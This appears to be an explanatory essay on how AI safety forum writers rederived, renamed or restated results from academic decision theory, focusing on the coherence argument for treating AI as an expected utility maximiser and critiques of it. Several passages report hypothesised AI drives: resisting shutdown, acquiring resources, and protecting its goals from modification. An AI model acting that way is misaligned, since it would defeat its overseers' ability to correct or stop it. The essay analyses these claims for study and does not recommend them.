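# How AI safety writing rederived and renamed results from academic decision theory

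## Academic decision theory, AI safety forums, and what counts as reinvention

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, or does choose, given its beliefs and preferences. The agent is usually a person, but the theory also applies to a firm, government or machine. Economists, philosophers and statisticians developed most of the theory during the twentieth century. Since about 2007, people worried about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on the same questions, publishing mainly on internet forums. The two groups have often arrived at the same ideas and given them different names.

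A writer may derive a known theorem independently, learn it from a textbook and give it a catchier name, or repeat it but forget one of its conditions. Critics have called all of this reinventing the wheel, but these are different cases, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of the theory and some care about what each writer already knew.

### Who writes where

The academic work appears in journals such as *Econometrica*, *Synthese* and *Theory and Decision*, and in books. Two of the founding books are *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage. Referees read journal articles before publication and expect the author to cite anyone who reached the same result earlier.

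The forum work appears mostly on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical research on making AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. Many of the ideas come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. LessWrong grew out of the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. Forum posts are published without peer review. Readers vote on them and debate them in the comments, and citations are optional.

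*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the 2000s as the decade when writers on AI risk moved from speculative futurism to decision theory and Bayesian probability, and began to treat a future AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. This approach appealed to them because they could reason about what an ideally rational agent would do, even though they could not inspect a machine far cleverer than a human. Its weakness, as Burden et al. also point out, is that humans are generally intelligent but do not obviously maximise anything.

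### Preferences, utility and the four axioms

Decision theorists start from preferences, which are comparisons. Suppose a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Bangkok. Utilities are numbers assigned to the cities so that a preferred city always gets a higher number. At this stage they show only the order, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 1, 2 and 3 or equally 1, 2 and 500.

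Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how much more a person likes one option than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff most, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent between the two offers. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is at 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so 1, 4 and 5 would serve equally well for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff.

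The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. All this assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their average in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that one can drop that assumption and put four conditions on her preferences in its place:

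- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered Amsterdam or Cardiff, she is never simply unable to rank them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If she likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam, she likes Cardiff better than Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who crosses a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accepts a tiny chance of death for ten dollars.
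- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery between B and some third thing is at least as good as the same lottery with A in B's place. If she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, she prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Amsterdam and staying at home.

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. This is a representation theorem, which proves that preferences of a certain kind can be described as maximising some quantity. The agent need not calculate anything. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent should obey the axioms, only what follows if it does. Savage later proved a companion result for agents who have to supply their own probabilities.

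Philosophers doubt several of the axioms, perhaps completeness most of all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. Neither seems better to her. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to one option would make her prefer it, but adding a seventh day at the beach does not make her prefer the holiday. Kay has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that a small improvement to one option does not settle. Many philosophers do not consider her irrational, because they think rationality governs the judgments a person actually makes and does not require a judgment about every pair of options. An economist who defines preference as whatever a person chooses will reply that Kay must eventually do something, so her preferences are automatically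 complete. Much of the later argument about AI agents depends on whether "preference" means a judgment or a choice.

The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous counterexample to independence. It can be set up as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Option one pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. Option two pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the sure $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to option two. Independence forbids the switch, because the change affected only a prize that both options share. No utility function over sums of money makes both choices maximize expected utility, yet many thoughtful people stand by them.

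### Decision trees and three ways of planning

The axioms concern one choice at a time. For a sequence of choices, theorists draw a decision tree, a diagram that starts at a single point and branches wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes, until each branch ends in an outcome. The theory of such sequences is called dynamic choice, and its oldest example is Homer's story of Ulysses and the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him when he begs for release. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) uses the story to motivate a theory of decision trees that a planner with limited powers has to cut short.

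A simplified decision tree for Ulysses has two choice points. In harbour, he decides whether to be bound or to sail free. If he sails free, he chooses again once he is within earshot of the song, either holding his course or steering for the rocks. In harbour, he would most like to hear the song and sail past unbound, next to hear it while tied up, and least of all to drown. But the song will change his ranking, and once he hears it he will want to steer for the rocks.

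A myopic chooser picks the branch that leads to the outcome he now likes best and ignores what he will want later. A myopic Ulysses sails free, intending to hold his course, and drowns. A sophisticated chooser predicts his own later choices and plans around them. A sophisticated Ulysses, like Homer's, sees that he would end up on the rocks if he sailed free, so he rules out hearing the song unbound and surviving. He has himself tied to the mast and survives, with an outcome he considers second best. A resolute chooser settles on the best plan at the start and carries it out, even where he would choose differently if he came to the later choice without a plan. A resolute Ulysses sails free, hears the song, and holds his course because that was the plan.

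The resolute Ulysses appeals because he does best of the three by the ranking he held in harbour. But once the song starts, he prefers the rocks, the rope is no longer available, and only his own willingness keeps him to the plan, so it is hard to say why he should follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have each argued that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even when it changes none of the payoffs. Others find this hard to accept. The Sirens are also an awkward example for distinguishing the three labels, because if nobody can resist the song, holding course is not an option on Ulysses' decision tree.

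### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about a different puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You have a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box in front of you, and you may take the closed box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what you will do. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change the contents.

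Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the news of it would be, weighting each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make, and let dollars stand in for utility. Then taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so evidential decision theorists take one box. With these sums, they would do the same for any predictor that is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

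Causal decision theorists count only what an act causes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice can't change whether the $1,000,000 is in the closed box. If the probability that it is there is p, taking only the closed box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So causal decision theorists take both.

Causal theorists then have to explain why people who reason their way tend to leave with $1,000 while the others leave with a million. In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser (2012) summarized the dispute as two retorts. Causal theorists ask what anybody can do if the world rewards irrationality, and their opponents reply, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Philosophers had been trading these arguments for decades, and forum writers have mostly sided with the second. When one reader commented under Muehlhauser's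 post that most specialists in decision theory take both boxes, the reply was that one-boxing wins and that this was all anyone needed to know.

### Four kinds of overlap

A forum idea can match an academic one in four ways. Rederivation is finding a known result independently. Renaming is giving a known result a new name. Restatement is repeating a known result without one of its conditions, so the new version is stronger than what has been proved. Recombination is joining known parts into a new whole. One post can contain more than one of these.

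Dates are the easiest evidence to get, but they establish little beyond who came first. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed axioms that yield more or less the theorem Savage published in 1954. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey gave neither a full proof nor much detail of how one would go. Savage still had most of the work to do, so the earlier sketch did not make his proof redundant.

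Citations show what an author knew, but missing citations are harder to interpret on a forum than in a journal. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, attributed the sparse citations in the Sequences partly to Yudkowsky's writing style and partly to his preference for working out philosophy alone. The first explanation is compatible with Yudkowsky having read the earlier work and the second suggests he hadn't, but readers can't tell from the text which one applies.

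Authors' own statements can settle whether they rederived a result. Muehlhauser sorted Yudkowsky's essays by how easily a reader might miss their academic counterparts, and set apart a group where he thought Yudkowsky had not known of the earlier work. That group includes Yudkowsky's decision theory, which resembles one that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had published in 2003. If Muehlhauser was right, this counts as rederivation, but his view is a colleague's guess, and a statement from Yudkowsky would be better evidence.

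One can check formal equivalence separately, without knowing what anyone had read. One translates the definitions of one version into the vocabulary of the other, then checks whether each result follows from the other and under what conditions. This can also reveal that a condition is missing. Recombination is the hardest kind to judge this way, because every part may have an exact precedent while the whole has none. In *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*, a thread that set out to map community jargon to academic terms, the forum user Arepo (2024) discussed "Moloch", a popular forum name for situations where competition leaves everyone worse off. Arepo conceded that the concept would add something if it usefully unified fields that nobody had unified before.

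### Conservation of expected evidence

One entry in that thread makes a good trial run, because the mathematics is short and the record is unusually full. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, began with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. If the accused was afraid, that proved her guilt; if she was calm, that proved it too. Yudkowsky's objection was that probability theory rules this out. Write H for a hypothesis and D for a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

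P(H) = P(H|D) × P(D) + P(H|not-D) × P(not-D)

Your present confidence in a hypothesis must equal the average of the confidence you would have after looking, weighted by how likely you are to see each result. So if fear counts as evidence of guilt, calm must count as evidence against it.

Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a car's battery is faulty. A tester lights up for 80 percent of faulty batteries and 5 percent of sound ones, so the chance that it lights up is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. If it does, the probability of a fault rises to 0.16/0.20, or 80 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.04/0.80, or 5 percent. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average probability after the test is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20, the same as before the test, because the 20 percent chance of a 60-point rise offsets the 80 percent chance of a 15-point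 drop.

The law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability and a workhorse of economics, is

E(Y) = E(E(Y|X))

In words, the average of a quantity Y equals the average of the estimates of Y that one would make after learning X. In the 2024 thread, Karthik Tadepalli pointed out that Yudkowsky's principle follows from this. If Y is 1 when the hypothesis H is true and 0 when it is false, and X records whether the evidence appeared, then the average of Y is the probability of H and the two equations are the same. The older law is more general, since Y can be a price or a temperature and X can take any number of values. Statisticians also had the version about beliefs. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, credits Goldstein (1983) with the result that the expected posterior probability equals the prior.

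The forum principle is therefore a special case of a textbook theorem. Tadepalli complained that neither the original post nor its comments acknowledged the law of iterated expectations. They did omit the standard name, except that a later comment links to the law of total expectation, another name for the same theorem. But the complaint is misleading, because Yudkowsky knew the law was not new. In 2007 a reader searched the web for the new phrase, found only Yudkowsky's post, and concluded that nobody else was aware of any such law. Yudkowsky answered that he had coined the phrase but was "certainly not the first person to point out the law". In 2012 Muehlhauser listed the post among those obviously connected to mainstream work and advised readers to see any textbook on Bayesian probability. LessWrong's wiki entry was giving both standard names by March 2023.

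Ben Millwood objected in the same thread that if an idea came into the community from the academic literature, nobody reinvented it, and at worst somebody was "rebranding the wheel". Millwood used this principle as the example, and allowed that new names can create barriers of jargon. The record supports the objection, since the equation was renamed rather than reinvented. The case of the reader with the search engine shows that a new name can make older literature hard to find, even for someone looking for it.

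In the same post, Yudkowsky also wrote that no plan could lead you to expect to become more confident in a fixed proposition than you are now. A reader objected that planning an action can itself be evidence. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a study showing that people who chew gum also carry a gene that protects against cancer, and said that taking up gum could not make you more confident that you have the gene. Another comment asked what would happen if an all-powerful being had decided who got the gene. That question restates Newcomb's problem, in which deciding to take only one box does make you more confident that the million is inside it.

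The equation still holds if you average over your own possible choices. If someone is 95 percent sure of being a one-boxer and faces a near-perfect predictor, taking one box raises their confidence that the million is there by about 5 percentage points, and taking both would lower it by about 95. Weighted by the probability of each choice, these changes cancel. The slogan about clever plans holds only if your choice of plan tells you nothing about the proposition, a condition Yudkowsky left out.

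## The claim that agents who cannot be exploited must maximise expected utility

Yudkowsky's slogan about clever plans lost a condition that few readers will ever need. AI safety writers lost a more important one in their best-known argument for treating advanced AI as an expected utility maximiser, which they call the coherence argument. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructed it in three steps:

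1. Theorems prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can describe it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to describe sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Someone who pays a dollar to swap a train ticket and another dollar to swap it back has followed a dominated strategy, because they could have kept the ticket and both dollars. Writers who accept that agents who avoid such strategies must maximise expected utility usually predict that AI systems of this kind will gather resources, resist shutdown and protect their goals from change. Much of the argument's appeal is that it seems to apply however the system is built.

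### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that AI systems able to rewrite themselves would converge on a design that he traced to von Neumann's work on economics. He explained why in a talk from the same year on his website (Self-Aware Systems, 2007). He expected self-improvement to remove "irrationalities and vulnerabilities", by which he meant places where the system could lose something or die, whatever methods engineers had started with, such as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem-provers.

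Omohundro's example was a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This traveller would keep paying for taxis around the same loop. A machine with the same preferences that could inspect its own code would notice the wasted money and fix the preferences. Omohundro thought that after enough of these repairs, the machine would become a rational economic agent. Arbital's explainer page *Coherence theorems* later borrowed the traveller example.

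He expected such agents to have drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The abstract of his next paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, also on Self-Aware Systems, adds that almost all of them would protect their utility functions from modification. For example, an agent that values winning at chess expects fewer wins if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent that.

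Thornley quotes Omohundro's promise of an appendix in which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem would be "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". That would have been a considerable result, because the original theorem shows only what follows if an agent obeys the four axioms, whereas Omohundro proposed to show that any agent that breaks them stands to lose something.

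Early critics mostly disputed the argument's psychological assumptions. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong assessment of Omohundro's forecast, cited humans as a counterexample, since they seldom try to become more rational and some have tried not to. The Puritan minister John Cotton, for instance, warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. One reader replied that such attitudes probably come from peculiarities of evolved human minds, which a machine need not share, but neither side checked Omohundro's appendix.

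Most people on LessWrong know this argument from Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which he wrote for Arbital. Yudkowsky uses a series of small cases to examine what goes wrong for someone who ignores expected utility, setting aside its academic standing. In one, a hospital administrator cares only about how many lives the hospital saves. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000 by buying the machine instead. To avoid such waste, he has to behave roughly as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds that idea repugnant.

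Yudkowsky concluded that a large family of coherence theorems all point to expected utility. In a footnote, he wrote that the cases in his essay were "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and that no mathematician would count them as proofs. For the proofs, he referred readers to named theorems with difficult mathematics. The essay's argument therefore depends on those theorems and on whether he interpreted them correctly.

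### The dean and the three contracts

The taxi rides are a rough version of a money pump, a sequence of trades, known in advance, that leaves an agent with something it likes less than what it could have kept. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955. A dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to him than the difference in prestige.

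The candidate starts with the full professorship. The dean charges him $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and $20 to return to the full professorship. The candidate prefers each new contract to the one he gives up, yet he ends with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

Someone who foresaw the whole sequence would not lose money this way. Suppose the first two swaps are free and the third costs $20. The candidate can work backwards. He knows he would accept the third swap, since he prefers the full professorship minus $20 to the associate professorship. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave him with the full professorship minus $20, which he likes less than the assistant professorship he would already have. So he accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and leaves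 as an assistant professor without having paid anything.

In Gustafsson's version, the dean asks for the money first, and even a far-sighted candidate pays. For $20, the candidate can keep the full professorship and receive no further offers. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship for nothing, and if he refuses that, the assistant professorship for nothing. A candidate who turned down all three offers would keep both the full professorship and the $20. But he knows that he would accept the last offer, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, so he would take the associate professorship at the second offer. At the first offer, he is therefore in effect choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, and he pays. Gustafsson extends the sequence until, by the same reasoning, the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

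Gustafsson states the argument's assumptions. The candidate must know every offer in advance, because losing money to a better-informed person need not be irrational. His preferences must stay fixed, and he must be willing to pay some small sum to get what he prefers. He also must not treat "the full professorship, bought when I could have had it free" as a separate and worse outcome. If he could redescribe outcomes that freely, no pattern of choices would count as irrational.

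The most contentious assumption is decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen from there. A resolute candidate would plan at the start to refuse all three offers, carry out the plan, and keep his $20. Gustafsson argues at length that such resoluteness is irrational, rather than assuming it.

### Eighty years of earlier pumps

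These ideas all predate 2007. Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that a cunning bettor could be sure of winning money from anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. The philosophers Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the example of the three professorships in 1955. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived the independence axiom from two conditions on dynamic choice. The agent must carry out the plan it made at the start, and its choice at each point must depend only on what can still happen from there. The second condition is close to separability.

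Hammond's result shows what Yudkowsky's most ambitious example takes for granted. The example is the Allais paradox with new numbers. People typically choose $1 million for certain over a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but a 45 percent chance of $5 million over a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Let u be utility and give "nothing" a utility of zero. The first choice then requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million)

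The second requires 0.5 × u($1 million) < 0.45 × u($5 million), and doubling both sides gives

u($1 million) < 0.9 × u($5 million)

No utility function can satisfy both preferences. To show how they can lose you money, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss and a switch. On heads you get nothing. On tails you get a sure $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90 percent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, the switch is at A, which gives you a 50 percent chance of $1 million. You prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. When the coin lands tails, you prefer the sure million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A.

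You have lost two cents, but only because you made a fresh decision after the toss. An agent that chose B as part of a plan and stuck to it would pay only one penny for the gamble it judged best at the start. Yudkowsky does not mention this possibility. LessWrong readers took it up in March 2026, in a long discussion of the independence axiom. They used Hammond's theorem to argue that an agent can give up the theorem's second condition, violate independence and still never pay twice.

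Before Gustafsson's attempt in 2022, nobody seems to have published careful money pumps for all the axioms of expected utility in one place. He found pumps he considered compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he found only an argument that is "almost" a money pump. It concerns an agent that refuses to accept even the smallest chance of some disaster. The agent will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and also a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be foolish, but the penny buys a little safety, so the agent has not suffered a guaranteed loss. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. The most thorough academic attempt therefore still fell short of what Omohundro had promised in an appendix fifteen years earlier.

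### What the cited theorems prove

Forum writers rarely say which theorems they mean. Yudkowsky names Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On expected utility* has sections on both and on Dutch books. Thornley collected the results that writers had called coherence theorems and compared each with the first premise of the argument.

Three of the theorems cited for this claim are representation theorems: von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's, and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. In the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem, the agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains and I have an umbrella", instead of lotteries. All three theorems assume complete preferences, and none involves trades, losses or exploiters.

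Dutch book theorems do involve exploitation. Suppose you think a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails. Someone offers you 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in return for one apple. You value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so you accept, and you are certain to lose 0.2 apples. In general, a bookmaker can find a set of bets that guarantees you a loss if and only if your degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A related result covers how you revise your beliefs when you get new evidence.

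These are constraints on belief, so a person can have impeccable probabilities for every coin, horse and election and still be unable to rank a beach holiday against a painting course. Cox's theorem is also about belief, and it does not involve exploitation. It assumes conditions that any reasonable numerical measure of plausibility might meet, such as reaching the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in, and proves that every measure meeting them can be rescaled into a probability.

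The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument requires. Suppose a farmer must plant before knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry, and that yields represent utilities. Rice yields 10 in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, millet does the reverse, and maize yields 4 in either. Tossing a coin to choose between rice and millet gives an average yield of 5 whatever the weather, so planting maize is a dominated strategy. Maize also never has the highest expected utility. If the chance of a wet summer is p, rice has an expected utility of 10p and millet 10(1 − p), and one of these is always at least 5. If maize yielded 6 instead, no mixture of rice and millet would dominate it, and it would have the highest expected utility for a farmer who thought wet and dry summers equally likely.

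According to Wald's theorem, under suitable conditions, a policy for acting on one's observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of non-zero probabilities to the possible circumstances. Yudkowsky called this the real argument and said he didn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. But the theorem assumes that the agent can already score every outcome on a single scale, as a farmer might score every crop in every kind of weather. An agent that can do this already has complete and transitive preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply to agents that lack such a scale.

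### Thornley's charges

Thornley therefore concluded that none of the theorems supports the first premise. He added that the mistake had stood for more than a decade, although anyone could have found it by reading the theorems. He also traced it to its apparent source in Omohundro's appendix, where he found two errors.

The first is that Omohundro ignored completeness, so he took preferences without cycles to be transitive and assumed that transitive preferences always put everything in a single order. Kay's preferences about the beach holiday and the painting course are a counterexample. She prefers seven days at the beach to six, and has no preference between the painting course and either holiday. Her preferences contain no cycle for the dean and the taxi drivers to exploit. Yet no utility function fits them, because seven days would need a higher number than six, and the painting course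 would need the same number as both.

The second error concerns continuity. For choices between lotteries, Omohundro offered what he described as a simpler variant of the economist Jerry Green's 1987 argument. Green assumed completeness, transitivity and continuity in order to defend the remaining von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, independence, and even then he claimed "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for it. Omohundro dropped those assumptions and claimed to have proved the whole theorem.

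The first error alone invalidates the derivation, because an agent with even one preferential gap falls outside expected utility theory. The second is less serious, because an agent that violates continuity can still be described as maximising something, although that may be a ranked list of utilities, with survival first and money used only to break ties. Such an AI could be just as dangerous as one that satisfies all four axioms.

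### Replies to Thornley

Thornley's post drew many objections, and the community has not settled the matter. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* topic page lists Yudkowsky's essay and Thornley's rebuttal at 158 points each.

Several readers complained that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" narrowly and then said that nothing met the definition. Yudkowsky had used the term more loosely, for any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, your choices have that kind of consistency". Thornley replied that others could use the term differently, but he argued that whichever kinds of behaviour and consistency they fill in, either no such theorem exists or it is too weak to support the coherence argument.

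One commenter wrote out a small theorem to show that coherence theorems exist. In it, an agent names the price it would pay to move from any situation to any other. If nobody can profit by moving the agent through a series of situations and back to where it started, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted that this was a theorem but observed that it proves only the absence of cycles. The commenter had already pointed out that the set-up assumes completeness, because an agent that can name a price for every move has no preferential gaps. They still disagreed about which assumptions a writer should state. The commenter thought that no English summary of a theorem can list them all. That is fair, but a writer does need to mention the ones a reader might reasonably reject, and philosophers have been rejecting completeness for decades.

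In the same exchange, Thornley agreed that the argument could be repaired. If one can show separately that advanced AI will have complete and transitive preferences, the complete class theorem supplies the rest of the argument for expected utility maximisation. Some defenders think completeness is automatic because they equate preference with choice. Others rely on Gustafsson's money pump for completeness, which Thornley thinks an agent can avoid by following a simple policy about options it has already turned down. Either way, completeness needs its own argument because the named theorems do not establish it.

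Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proved a theorem that involves no trades. An agent moves from state to state in steps, each action leads to one known result, and only the final state has any value. For example, an agent might move between three towns, each within a day's walk of the others, and care only about where it is on the last day. Its policy is to stay where it is. If that policy is optimal, Ayr must be at least as good as Bath, because an agent that starts in Ayr could reach Bath but stays. By the same reasoning, Bath must be at least as good as Ayr, and the third town must be as good as either. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three towns have equal value, in which case the agent's actions make no difference to the value it gets.

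The general proof works the same way. Suppose a policy sometimes ends in final state A when it could have reached B, and elsewhere ends in B when it could have reached A. The policy can be optimal only if A and B have equal value. If a chain of these equalities links all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care where it ends up. Otherwise, there is always a way to assign the states values, not all equal, that makes the policy optimal.

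The theorem answers two common objections. It does not require an exploiter, so it holds even if nobody would bother to money-pump an AI. The
other objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. This is true if value can be attached to every step, but Wentworth and Lorell attach value only to the final state.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not establish the first premise. It involves no uncertainty, so it concerns utility rather than expected utility, and they say that uncertainty about the current state would break the proof. They also define preference as choice, which assumes completeness. An agent with a preferential gap between every pair of towns might stay put for that reason. The theorem proves that no interesting utility function fits its behaviour, but the agent never ends up anywhere it likes less than a town it could have reached, so it has not pursued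 a dominated strategy.

A reader commenting on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* had a different worry. Hardly anyone disputes that an AI can be described as maximising some utility function, the reader argued, but the alarming predictions depend on it maximising utility over particular things, such as resources or distant outcomes. The reader saw no argument that a superintelligence would do this. LessWrong users were nevertheless citing Wentworth and Lorell's theorem in September 2025, in a discussion of what it would mean for an AI to become more like a utility maximiser.

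### A tendency instead of a theorem

One can also argue, without claiming a proof, that avoiding waste pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) argued this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, two years before Thornley's post, in reply to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had argued that coherence alone predicts nothing, because even a creature that lies on the ground twitching is maximising expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

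Grace replied that an agent can look coherent from outside and still be in conflict inside. She described an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes $1 off for agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evenings only, when it started with an ordinary membership at $5. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if it wants both a good membership and to save money, and weighs the two differently each time, then the program or its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency. Grace guessed that such repairs would usually make a system pursue goals more effectively, and would seldom make it content just to twitch.

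This argument is more plausible than the original, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. Grace admitted that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices after having hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent.

Philosophers have doubted the second premise on similar grounds. A money pump needs an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences and can supply the right goods in the right order, and in practice fraud and bargaining power are easier ways to take someone's money. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort and computing time that developers could use to improve the system in other ways. Organisations under fierce competition tolerate such inconsistency. Companies still decide by majority vote, even though three directors who each rank three projects consistently can produce majorities that favour the first over the second, the second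 over the third and the third over the first.

### A restatement

The first premise of the coherence argument restates the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Omohundro credited von Neumann in his abstract and did not rename the theorem. He tried to derive it from weaker assumptions, but left out completeness and continuity. Yudkowsky repeated this stronger claim, although his footnote shows he knew he had not proved it. The money pumps were already decades old, and both men used them much as philosophers had.

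AI safety writers put these arguments to a new use. Davidson, Hammond and Gustafsson asked what rationality requires of an agent, whereas Omohundro and Yudkowsky wanted to predict what machines would do. Someone who thinks Kay irrational can tell her that she ought to make up her mind, but a forecaster has to show that training or self-modification will close the gaps in an AI's preferences. The missing axiom therefore matters more in the forum version than in the academic one, because an engineer might be able to deliberately build a machine that violates it.

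## Modelling incomplete preferences as a committee of agents

In the LessWrong post *Why Subagents?* (2019), published more than three years before Thornley's, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth accepted that an agent can lack a preference between two options without wasting anything. He argued that such an agent behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function. Economists had been studying utility without completeness since 1962, and by 2004 they had proved most of the results Wentworth wanted.

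### The pizza and the committee

Wentworth imagined an agent that prefers pizza with pepperoni, mushroom or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. It refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would make either swap for free. This agent never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, so nobody can pump money out of it.

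We can assign numbers to these preferences by ignoring the missing comparison. Suppose we draw an arrow from each pizza to every pizza the agent likes better. If the arrows never form a loop, we can line up the pizzas so that every arrow points forward, and use each pizza's place in the line as its utility. Cheese gets 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. Wentworth called this a "weak utility" function. Whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number, but the agent does not always prefer the option with the higher number. Wentworth added, "I don't know of any standard term for this in the literature."

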